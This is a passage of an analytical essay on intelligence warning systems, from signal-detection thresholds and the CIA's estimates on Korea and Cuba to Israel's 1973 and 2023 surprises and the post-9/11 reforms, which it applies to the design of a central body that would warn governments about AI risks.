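Real officials have limited attention, unlike Blackwell's ideal decision-maker, who reads everything instantly and never tires. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, notes that a person can typically extract only part of the relevant information even from limited raw data, and that decisions must also be timely. A single page that officials read before deciding is more useful to them than a full set of reports they don't open in time.

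Under the pooling formula, an official with time for only two of the nine independent reports has a d′ of about 0.7 and catches 17% of dangers at a 5% false-alarm rate. A central body that pools all nine starts with a d′ of 1.5. Its summary could lose just over half of that sensitivity to clumsy editing before the official would do better with the two raw reports, which seems a strong argument for central bodies.

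The argument for a central body weakens when its sources share errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the two raw reports catch 15% and a perfect synthesis of all nine catches only 20%. If the summary loses more than about a quarter of its sensitivity, it does worse than the two raw reports. Overlapping sources therefore leave a central body with less to gain from pooling and less room for bad editing.

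A sensible compromise would be a short conclusion with a stated probability and the main reasons for doubt, with the evidence attached for those who want it. The doubts need to appear near the top, because if they are in an annex, ministers who don't open it will see only the conclusion.

### Which mistake gets the office into trouble

So far the threshold for warning has been a free choice, but the people who set it may be influenced by how mistakes would affect their careers. Suppose an unheeded danger would harm a country 20 times as much as a false alarm. The government should then act whenever the probability of danger exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. If the central body's staff suffer equally for either mistake, they will prefer to wait until the probability reaches 50%. If they suffer only for missed dangers, they will warn about everything. Better evidence wouldn't correct this, because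 the staff would still be applying the wrong threshold to it.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe American intelligence agencies as the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". When critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. Different critics then attack it for the resulting false alarms, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. This cycle doesn't necessarily make anyone better at telling real dangers from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers contrast the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, where critics said the agencies had failed to connect the dots, with the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, where critics said they had connected too many.

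McClelland finds the same pattern in two naval incidents. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but thought it harmless. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the Stark crew's failure to recognize the threat probably made commanders readier to accept false alarms. Two events can't establish that, but he also cites experiments in which people moved their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms changed.

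Different offices can learn opposite lessons. According to McClelland, terrorism analysts learned that missing an attack was far worse for them than raising many false alarms. Analysts who warned about weapons programmes learned from the Iraq affair to hold back. Outsiders don't agree on which error was worse either. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that the more serious failures came after 11 September, including the false intelligence on Iraq. If a central body combines judgements from offices with such different thresholds for warning and doesn't correct for them, the result will reflect which errors each office fears as well as its evidence.

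Agencies can also avoid blame by making claims too vague to score. Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies under this kind of pressure to obscure their track records. McClelland searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates from several years and found that they made little use of the probability words they define. The writers preferred "could", which makes an estimate impossible to prove wrong. McClelland doesn't attribute this to fear of blame, but vague estimates would protect their writers from blame.

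An AI body would probably feel both pressures at different times. Before any disaster, its false alarms would bring immediate complaints from companies and from ministers who had used up political support by acting on them, while its misses would mostly go unnoticed. After a disaster, people would ask why the office responsible for warnings had not given one. The theory suggests that such a body will warn too little before a disaster and too much after one, unless somebody protects it from both sets of critics. Tetlock and Mellers would do this by scoring forecasts for accuracy under rules that rival political camps have agreed on in advance. They admit that nobody knew how accurate the agencies were or how much they could improve.

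### What the models leave out

All of these models take the supply of evidence as given, but a central body can change what evidence people find and what they are willing to share. Tetlock and Mellers note that central coordination makes it easier to connect pieces of evidence, while decentralised collection makes it easier to search creatively for evidence worth connecting. Sharing also creates risks for those who hold secrets. In 2010 a soldier copied thousands of confidential documents from a network that let American agencies share information, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA had stayed off the network, a decision that then looked wise. A source that fears leaks, lawsuits or embarrassment may give the central body less than it used to give a trusted colleague.

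The basic calculations also leave out time. Waiting for the ninth report raises d′, but the danger may arrive before the report does. If a warning has to pass through three offices in turn and each takes a month, it will arrive too late for a government that has two months to act, however accurate the offices are.

Warnings can also change the events they describe. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) lists this as one of the obstacles to learning in intelligence work, because predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If officials act on a true warning and prevent an attack, the warning may look like a false alarm in the record, so a body could score badly even if it did its job well.

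The biggest problem with applying the theory to AI is that it works best with many similar cases whose outcomes eventually become known. Radiologists can check their readings against thousands of later diagnoses, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate d′ or the base rate. The worked figures are therefore useful for comparing arrangements, but not for predicting how often a real body would be right.

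The models also stop at the moment when somebody issues the warning. They don't cover whether a minister believes it, or how many false alarms it takes before the minister stops listening. They do, however, make several predictions that history and experiments can test:

- Combining sources should reveal dangers that none of them recognised alone. The benefit should be small where the sources drew on the same informant, dataset or assumption.
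- If a reform only moves the threshold, misses and false alarms will change in opposite directions, typically after a scandal. If it improves sensitivity, an agency can reduce both.
- Rival channels should produce fewer misses and more false alarms than a single channel with several layers of approval.
- A text that many parties must approve should lose strength between draft and publication. If the process is too cautious overall, later events should exceed its projections more often than they fall short.
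- Officials who receive probabilities and reasons should judge better than those who receive only a conclusion, provided that they have time to read them. Under time pressure the advantage should shrink or reverse.
- A central body should become more cautious after criticism for a false alarm and less cautious after criticism for a miss, even if its evidence has not changed.

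## Central intelligence after Pearl Harbor, and Israel's opposite remedy after 1973

The United States and Israel responded to surprise attacks in opposite ways, and both were later surprised again. After the Second World War, the United States tried to make its intelligence less fragmented by making one official responsible for combining what every agency knew. Israel had something close to a single assessor in 1973, and that assessor was wrong, so an official commission recommended several competing ones.

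### One person to answer for the whole picture

The wish for a single office was older than Pearl Harbor. Garthoff (2005), in *Directors of Central Intelligence as Leaders of the U.S. Intelligence Community, 1946–2005*, quotes a call from 1919 to weld the federal intelligence bureaus into one. Congress began its hearings on Pearl Harbor in November 1945, and President Harry Truman acted before they had finished. In January 1946 he set up a small Central Intelligence Group under a Director of Central Intelligence, who had to "correlate and evaluate" what the State, War and Navy departments collected. (An earlier draft had asked for a "synthesis", but Truman disliked the word. The draftsman guessed that it reminded him of "synthetic".)

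The National Security Act of July 1947 replaced the Group with the Central Intelligence Agency and kept the phrase. The agency's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, later said that the Pearl Harbor inquiry had strongly influenced Congress. Some witnesses suggested a board or a committee, but Congress wanted one person to be responsible for the result.

The Act gave the director a duty but very little power over the people he depended on. The armed services and the State Department kept their own intelligence staffs and did not want a superior. CIA (1971), an internal history, describes an early coordinating staff that spent its energy haggling with the agencies over draft directives, which they eventually compromised into "ambiguity or meaninglessness". Joint estimates went little better. The CIA wrote a draft from whatever material it could get, circulated it for comment, accepted the objections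 it found reasonable and circulated it again, nearly all by memo.

General Walter Bedell Smith, who became director in October 1950, made the system work. He set up an Office of National Estimates to do little but write National Intelligence Estimates. He put a Board of National Estimates in charge of it, whose members had no administrative duties and spent their days reading secret reports and arguing about drafts. The first members included a Harvard historian, an economist, a Boston lawyer, a general and an admiral. The whole office had fewer than 60 people in 1951 and fewer than 70 ten years later.

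### How the agencies wrote an estimate and disagreed with it

A normal estimate took six to eight weeks, and a big one on Soviet forces could take as many months.

1. A policymaker asked for an estimate, and a committee of the agencies' intelligence chiefs decided whether to take it on.
2. The Office wrote terms of reference, which set out the questions that mattered to the reader whether or not anybody could answer them. Collectors used these as a guide to what they should look for.
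3. Each agency sent in a written contribution.
4. The Office's staff wrote a short draft with the conclusions at the front, and the Board revised it.
5. Representatives of the agencies met the Board and went through the draft paragraph by paragraph.
6. The intelligence chiefs met with the director in the chair. Each of them either accepted the text or put a dissent in a footnote.

Under the rule on dissent, the estimate legally belonged to the director. The other chiefs could not outvote him, even if they all disagreed, and he could not make them sign. An agency that disagreed could write what it liked in a footnote, at almost any length. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the Office from 1952 to 1967, thought that estimates would have been meaningless platitudes if the agencies had had to compromise on every controversial point. Approval did not have to be unanimous, so a single objector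 could not block a sentence. Chairmen still softened some sharp sentences to avoid further dissents.

Dissents could reflect an agency's own interests. In the late 1950s the Air Force, which wanted more bombers itself, dissented to say that the Soviet Union would greatly enlarge its heavy bomber force. The Navy objected to any hint that North Vietnam was supplying its forces in the South by sea, because American patrols were supposed to be preventing this. The footnotes at least showed readers which agency held each view, so they could allow for its interests. A dissent's position also affected whether hurried readers would see it. One agency wanted several hundred words of dissent printed beside the conclusions, but the chairman made it shorten that version and leave the full argument further back.

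Board members could also agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the danger. An estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent then asked the Board members, who had approved the phrase, what odds they had meant. One said 80%, another said 20%, and the rest were in between. This is an unusual kind of uncertainty absorption, because the phrase hid the members' doubts from each other as well as from the reader. Kent drew up a table matching words to odds, but he never got everybody to use it.

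For almost three years in the 1950s, the Office tried to measure its own accuracy by comparing about a hundred old estimates with later events. This worked for things like economic growth or the date of a new weapon. For political judgements, the staff often had only a newer estimate to compare the old one with, and the intelligence chiefs let the exercise lapse.

### A separate watch for sudden attack

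Six weeks is too long to wait if an attacker's forces are already moving, so the agencies also built a faster warning system. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* traces it to late 1949, when each agency named officers to follow a checklist of signs that the Soviet Union was preparing for war. The agencies were still negotiating the charter of a Watch Committee when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. They re-formed the committee that winter and gave it a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, in 1954.

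The committee consisted of senior officers from the agencies, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*. It looked only for preparations to attack the United States, its forces abroad or its allies in the immediate future, and it looked mostly in the communist countries. *Watchman for All Seasons* adds that warning sometimes takes courage, because somebody has to argue for the ominous reading of the evidence. The government may have wanted a separate committee because arguing for that reading is a different job from finding text that most agencies can accept.

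The Center still suffered from fragmentation. According to CIA's *The Watch Committee*, a set of internal notes, the Center had no direct links to the military warning centres around the world. Some information arrived late, some came only through informal contacts, and some never came. CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) acknowledges that several studies had criticised both the Center and the Watch Committee over the years. The director abolished both that year and set up a new warning staff.

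### China enters the Korean War

The new central intelligence system soon faced its first test. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were driving the North Koreans back towards the Chinese border, and the question was whether China would intervene.

There were plenty of signs that China might enter the Korean War. In early September 1950 American analysts already thought conditions were right for some kind of Chinese participation, probably covert, and they knew that the headquarters of a large Chinese formation had moved up to the border. Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, then made a threatening speech. CIA (1950), a report from early October, noted that some people saw in the speech an intention to occupy North Korea, but interpreted it as meaning "less drastic actions". On 12 October the CIA gave the president a joint estimate, endorsed by the State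 Department and all three armed services, that full-scale Chinese intervention was possible but not probable in 1950.

Chinese troops began crossing the border a week later. CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), a National Intelligence Estimate dated 8 November, put their number at 30,000 to 40,000. The real number was several times higher, but the Chinese had avoided detection by marching at night and hiding during the day. A revised estimate on 24 November still left open whether China had committed itself to a full-scale offensive. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, began an offensive that day, and the Chinese attacked in overwhelming strength the next day.

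The agencies had shared their information and reached one judgement for the president, as Congress wanted. But they also all assumed that Moscow would decide, that Moscow did not want a general war, and that the best moment for China to intervene had passed, so combining their views could not correct the error they shared.

Historians disagree about how much to blame the analysts. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, criticises them but also describes MacArthur's low opinion of Chinese forces. MacArthur and his intelligence chief kept insisting that China would not intervene in force even after Chinese units had attacked their troops. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* quotes the view that the disaster was predictable and happened because a policymaker wanted intelligence to support what he already believed. In *A Personal Perspective*, Patton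 (2002), who had worked on the subject at the time, calls Rose's article unjust to the analysts, including those who were wrong. MacArthur was stubborn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates before the attack did not strongly contradict him.

It was also an early and perhaps unfair test, because Smith had been director for less than a week when the October estimate came out.

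### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

That excuse does not apply to Cuba. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large quantities of arms there, and on 19 September the intelligence chiefs approved an estimate of the purpose of the shipments. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) reprints its conclusions. The chiefs judged that the arms were meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They explicitly considered medium-range missiles and agreed that the Soviet Union could gain a "considerable military advantage" from them. But they thought such a step was incompatible with Soviet practice and policy, and that a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

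Kent's defence begins with the evidence. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports over six months, and even with hindsight the CIA's inspector general could find only eight that might relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these at most should have seized an analyst's attention, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, also puts the first credible report after that date, on 21 September. Soviet secrecy was also very good. According to Heitchue (2022), the planners did not trust even coded messages and carried everything by hand.

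Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on how the Soviet Union usually behaved. Its leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how Americans felt about Cuba, so putting missiles there looked far too risky. Kent insisted that this reasoning was sound and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had made a mistake. He saw the outcome as a kind of vindication, because the Americans reacted as strongly as the estimators had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

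This last argument is weak, because readers needed to know what Khrushchev would do, whether or not it was wise. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) notes that Kent knew well the mental traps that analysts fall into, and concludes that knowing about them is not enough. Absher, one of the Office's two Latin America analysts at the time, drew the lesson that an adversary may not believe American warnings.

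Kent is more convincing on why the Office did not just assume the worst. An estimator who reports every possible danger will never look careless, but his readers will either stop listening or do something rash. Still, the estimators could have given odds instead of either assuming the worst or calling the missiles unlikely. From their wording, the president could not tell whether they meant one chance in five or one in fifty. If they had told him "one chance in ten", he might well have ordered more reconnaissance flights, a small expense compared with the harm of a nuclear surprise.

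Kent also explains why the Office did not revise the estimate when the later reports arrived. The Office reopened an estimate only if the subject was important and firm new evidence pointed to a significant change. He thought the new reports would have justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence about a possible threat, but that these changes would not have driven anybody to urgent action. He adds that policymakers were getting the same reports through the daily intelligence service. He may be right, but the most authoritative document on the subject went unchanged for nearly four weeks while evidence against it accumulated.

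### The director who disagreed with his own estimate

One senior person, the director John McCone, did expect missiles. He had argued since August that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba made most sense as protection for something more valuable, probably ballistic missiles aimed at the United States. *Cuban Missile Crisis CIA Documents* shows that he was on his honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September. He cabled his doubts to Washington, but his deputy, General Marshall Carter, did not pass the cables to the White House.

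So the estimate went out in the name of a director who did not believe it. Any other intelligence chief with McCone's view could have written a footnote, but the director could not dissent from his own paper. Allen Dulles got round this in 1956, when he was director and stood alone in a dispute over arms for Israel, by putting the majority's view in one paragraph and his own in the next. Nobody did the same for McCone. Kent's defence of the estimate mentions him only as "a notable among us", and an editor later added his name in brackets.

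McCone pressed for flights directly over western Cuba after he came back, and one of them found the missiles. His case shows how a central body can filter out the view of its own head. He may not have had a better method, since he had the same limited evidence as everyone else, and people who guess the worst are occasionally right.

### Team B

One way to keep a good minority view from being buried in a single text is to have rival teams argue from the same secret evidence. The CIA tried this in 1976, after critics, including the president's advisory board on intelligence, complained that intelligence estimates underrated the Soviet Union. The director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders write competing assessments. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims and is usually what people mean by Team B.

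Its members argued that the Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. They accused the CIA of counting weapons instead of asking what the weapons were for, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. These criticisms were reasonable to raise, especially after the Cuban missile crisis.

Their specific claims were unreliable. They expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. They found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway, a claim that no evidence could have counted against.

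The trouble began with the selection, because the organisers deliberately picked people who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. A panel chosen that way warns more readily, whether or not it understands the evidence any better. A third team inclined to think the CIA too gloomy would have made the exercise more informative, but nobody set one up.

### Israel spreads the job around

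Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The research department of the Israeli army's Military Intelligence dominated national intelligence assessment. Its chiefs believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis still call this theory "the conception". The chiefs could see both armies massing on the borders, but they explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. They rated the chance of war as low until a well-placed agent of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, told its head that the attack would come the next day.

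This problem differed from the one Congress had found in 1946, because somebody in Israel was looking at all the evidence and misread it. The commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, therefore wanted more assessors. In 1974 it recommended a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, a research and assessment capability in Mossad, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Military Intelligence also set up a small internal unit to act as devil's advocate. Its staff look at the same material as everybody else and write papers arguing that the accepted view is wrong.

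The reform was never as plural as it sounds, because Military Intelligence remained by far the largest assessor and its view still carried the most weight. Having several assessors also cannot make warnings unambiguous. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor to argue that planners who count on an unambiguous warning gain a false sense of security.

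On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas gunmen broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. That November, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack but thought the group couldn't carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had held an exercise that matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the warning. The army's own inquiry, summarised in February 2025, found that its officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

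According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's-advocate unit circulated papers in September 2023 questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred. The reports don't establish that he foresaw an invasion, and a general challenge to an assumption is easier to set aside than a warning that gives a date and a place. The unit's role may also have weakened its objections, since readers know that a devil's advocate has to disagree and may discount what he writes. Israel had a second assessor watching Gaza, its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, but it also failed to give a warning in time.

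### Why Betts expected reforms to disappoint

The political scientist Richard Betts had predicted this sort of disappointment in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which argues that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures. The evidence is ambiguous, so honest analysts will read it differently, and their judgements are ambivalent. Reforms also weaken, because people stop taking a precaution seriously after years without an attack.

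Betts's most important claim is that the major failures came mainly from leaders' psychology, and much less from analysts missing relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. If he is right, a better-organised intelligence service will produce more good warnings, but leaders will still often ignore them.

Betts reviews the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, several competing advocates, devil's advocates and merging organisations. He finds that each either demands more time than leaders have or creates a new problem while solving an old one. The cases support his finding to a fair extent. Combining assessments in Washington produced one confident error about Cuba. Team B reduced the risk of underestimating an enemy by overestimating him, and Israel's devil's advocate was easy to ignore.

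However, even if failures are inevitable, a government still cares how often they happen. Hospitals can't abolish infections, but it matters a great deal whether one patient in ten gets one or one in a thousand. Betts's argument implies that no central body can prevent every surprise, but it leaves open whether one might prevent a good share of them. Cuba also fits his account badly, because in September 1962 the analysts, not the president, dismissed the right answer.

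### Dahl's successes, and the trouble with studying failures

Most studies of intelligence start from a disaster and look for the ignored warning. Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, also looks at attacks that governments stopped. He finds that stopping an attack depended on precise, tactical intelligence about it and on leaders who were willing to listen and act, rather than on more imagination or better analysis.

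His central comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. In the spring of 1942 American codebreakers knew that Japan would attack a place it called "AF", which they suspected was Midway. They arranged for the island's garrison to report in an unencrypted radio message that its water plant had broken down. They soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed his codebreakers and had his carriers waiting.

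Dahl then tests the idea on other classic surprise attacks and on terrorism. He compares the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informer inside the group. An appendix lists failed plots against American targets from 1987 to 2012.

This is better evidence than a list of disasters, but it has limits. Governments publicise the plots they foil, and some of those might have come to nothing anyway. It's also hard to judge how receptive a leader was without being influenced by the outcome. If the Japanese had attacked somewhere else, historians might now describe Nimitz as gullible. The two conditions are also hard to separate, because a precise warning helps make a leader receptive.

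Midway is also weaker evidence against central bodies than it first seems. The codebreakers reached their precise forecast through fusion, by putting together many fragments of Japanese messages. Unlike the analysts who wrote the Cuba estimate, they could also go and collect the missing piece. An evidence synthesis body that can only read what others send it could not have used the water plant trick, but one that could ask a company to run a particular test on an AI model might be able to do something similar.

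The choice of cases also makes it hard to tell whether the central estimate helped. From 1950 the agencies put most of the big questions through it, so most of the big American failures after that date were bound to involve it, even if it had halved the number of failures. To measure its effect, somebody would have to count attacks that followed a warning, attacks that came without one, warnings with no attack, and quiet periods in which nobody warned. Histories of famous surprises mostly cover attacks that came without a warning.

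Such histories are good at showing how a warning can get lost. One case, Cuba, is enough to prove that a central body can leave out its own director's warning, but not that this happens often. The Office of National Estimates took part in more than 1,500 estimates over 23 years, and people still argue about only a handful of them. Kent believed that hundreds of the estimates had been right, and he may well have been correct, but his Office had stopped doing the studies that could have checked this.

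## The intelligence reforms after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, American intelligence still relied on one official, the Director of Central Intelligence, to combine what every agency knew. That day, 19 al Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, concluded that in practice nobody had been in charge. Congress responded by creating a new central official with a central office for terrorism.

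### Two leads that went nowhere

In January 2000 the CIA tracked a group of suspected al Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, and knew that one of them, Khalid al Mihdhar, had a US visa. The group then flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them. According to *The Attack Looms*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Mihdhar and a companion, Nawaf al Hazmi, landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. In March the CIA's Bangkok station reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist, and the Commission found that neither the visa nor the flight came to the FBI's attention. The two men moved to San Diego and lived there under their own names.

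The Commission counted four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have resumed tracking the two men. On 11 June, for example, FBI agents investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole, saw photographs from Kuala Lumpur at a meeting with a CIA analyst. The analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, but nobody asked him and he did not mention it. The two men went on the watchlist on 24 August, seven weeks after Mihdhar had returned from a trip abroad. FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find him, but marked the request as routine, which gave the office 30 days. On 11 September the two men boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon.

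The other lead was lost inside the FBI. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He suggested that the FBI list the schools, make contacts there, discuss the idea with other agencies and get visa information on the students. Congressional and Justice Department investigators later found that analysts at headquarters had read the memo, discussed it and closed the lead in August. According to the Commission, no manager at headquarters saw the memo until after the attacks.

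The Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have exposed the plot, because Williams was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. But it might have made the FBI take Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously. Agents in Minnesota had arrested Moussaoui, a flight student, in August for overstaying his visa. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, heard about him within about a week, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and treated him as the FBI's case. The existing central official therefore received one of the best clues but did not connect it with anything.

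An earlier congressional inquiry had treated the case of Hazmi and Mihdhar as a failure to use the watchlist. *Staff Statement 2*, by the Commission's staff, accepts that this might literally be true but looks for a deeper cause. The Commission's final report compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. This comparison describes the hunt for Hazmi and Mihdhar fairly well, but it is less convincing for the Phoenix memo, because the analysts who received the memo read it and closed the lead.

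### An agreed mistake about Iraq

While the Commission was working, the Senate Intelligence Committee was investigating a false alarm. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies had issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which senators wanted before they voted on going to war. They wrote it in about three weeks. They judged, mostly with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

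The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and compared the estimate's main judgements with the reports behind them. In July 2004 the committee concluded that most of these judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared sources and assumptions. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until 2004. The committee also described "layering", a form of uncertainty absorption in which analysts built new judgements on those in earlier documents without carrying the doubts forward.

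The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. It found no compelling case that Iraq was making a serious effort to get nuclear weapons. It also doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, and it called reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The bureau was right about all this, but it shared the other agencies' wrong judgement on chemical and biological weapons.

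Its dissent had little effect. The general objection appeared at the end of the summary, but the remark about uranium was in an annex. The public version, released a few days later, mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without naming the State Department. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. On 11 October the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise force. A more prominent dissent might not have changed the result, but most senators voted without seeing the full argument against the nuclear claim.

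The Senate committee published its findings on Iraq less than two weeks before the Commission published its report. Congress therefore wrote one law in response to both the missed September 11 attacks, before which the agencies had shared too little information, and the false alarm over Iraq, on which they had agreed too easily.

### What Congress created

The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* moved the job of leading all the intelligence agencies from the head of the CIA to a Director of National Intelligence. The Director is the president's main intelligence adviser, sets priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence, and draws up the national intelligence budget.

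The Director of National Intelligence had limited power over the agencies. Under the original terms, the money he moved out of an agency each year had to be less than $150 million and less than 5% of its budget, unless the agency's head agreed to more. The biggest agencies remained part of the Pentagon, and Congress added that the new arrangements must not override the legal responsibilities of department heads. The 9/11 Commission had wanted the post to be inside the president's executive office, but Congress put it outside and required nominees to have "extensive national security expertise".

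Congress also gave the National Counterterrorism Center three main jobs. It analyses and integrates the government's intelligence on terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism. It keeps the central record of known and suspected terrorists. It plans counterterrorism work that involves several agencies, and it can assign roles in these plans but cannot order anyone to carry out an operation.

The National Intelligence Council, the successor to Sherman Kent's Office of National Estimates, moved into the Director's office and continued to write National Intelligence Estimates. Partly because of Iraq, the law also required the Director to arrange for alternative analysis and to appoint people to check the agencies' work for bias and poor sourcing.

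Fusion centres extended the system to the police. States and cities run them with federal grants so that local officers can see national intelligence and share what they notice with federal analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) dates them from 2003, and by 2012 there were 72.

### Doubts about the diagnosis and the cure

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought that the Commission's proposals did not follow from its own account of the attacks. In a New York Times essay of August 2004, and then in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he gave other reasons why nobody had put the clues together. There was too much information for any single database, some secrets were dangerous to share, and agencies hoarded information because it gave them power. Posner argued that a new director would not remove these obstacles, and would probably delay intelligence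 on its way to the president and reduce the number of competing interpretations the president received. The Iraq estimate supports his worry about losing competing interpretations, although his critics can reply that the Act let every agency keep its own analysts.

The political scientist Amy Zegart asked why the agencies had not reformed themselves. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence and counterterrorism that official and independent studies had made between the end of the Cold War and the attacks. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268. She argues that organisations find it hard to change their habits, that politicians gain few votes by reforming secret agencies, and that power in Washington is so divided that opponents can usually block a change. The Pentagon's success in limiting the new Director's powers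 fits this account well. However, her count gives a trivial recommendation the same weight as a major one, and some of the 268 may have deserved to fail. Defenders of the reform can also point to a later rule that officers must serve outside their own agency before they reach senior rank, which gives ambitious people a reason to learn how other agencies work.

Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, rejected the diagnosis. In "Good Literature and Bad History" (2006) he argued that the agencies had warned about al Qaeda often and well, and that the Commission had played this down to make its case for reorganisation. The Commission's own figures give him some support, since the president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001. Pillar also argued that the Iraq estimate did not cause the war,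 because the Bush administration had already decided on it. If he is right, the main problem in both cases was closer to leaders disregarding intelligence than to agencies failing to combine it, and a new central office would not have solved that problem.

The Commission argued that a series of briefings cannot replace one authoritative assessment, in a passage quoted by *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a commentary on its report. National intelligence estimates provoke debate and get noticed in Congress, but the agencies produced none on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks. In January 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, was still asking for a decision on whether al Qaeda was a "first order threat".

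Pillar is surely right that senior officials had received the warning, but it is less clear that they believed it. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the 9/11 Commission observed that the United States had made a vastly larger effort to contain Serbia than to counter al Qaeda. An estimate that gave a probability of mass casualties might have changed some minds, but nobody can test that now.

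### The airliner plot of December 2009

Five years after it opened, the new centre faced a case much like the one that led to its creation. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight as it approached Detroit. His bomb caught fire but did not explode properly. Before the attack, his father had spoken to American officials in Nigeria, and embassy staff had recommended putting the son on the No Fly List.

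The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) draws on hearings, briefings and documents from seven agencies and offices. The committee identified 14 points of failure. Two concerned the attacker's visa and the watchlists, and the other 12 were reasons nobody had connected the intelligence about him.

Some of these were ordinary failures to get information to the people who needed it. The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from reading reports in the FBI's own systems. But committee members Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr wrote that the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had each had access to all the relevant reports. Analysts at both were watching for attacks in Yemen, where the al Qaeda branch behind the plot was based, not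 for a threat to the United States. The Center's watchlisting staff created a basic record for Abdulmutallab from the information they received and did not search for more.

The White House review of the attempted Christmas Day bombing in 2009 blamed a failure to "identify, correlate, and fuse" the intelligence. According to CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11*, the Obama administration said this failure to understand intelligence was different from the failure to share it before 11 September 2001, but the Senate committee thought that some of the old problems remained.

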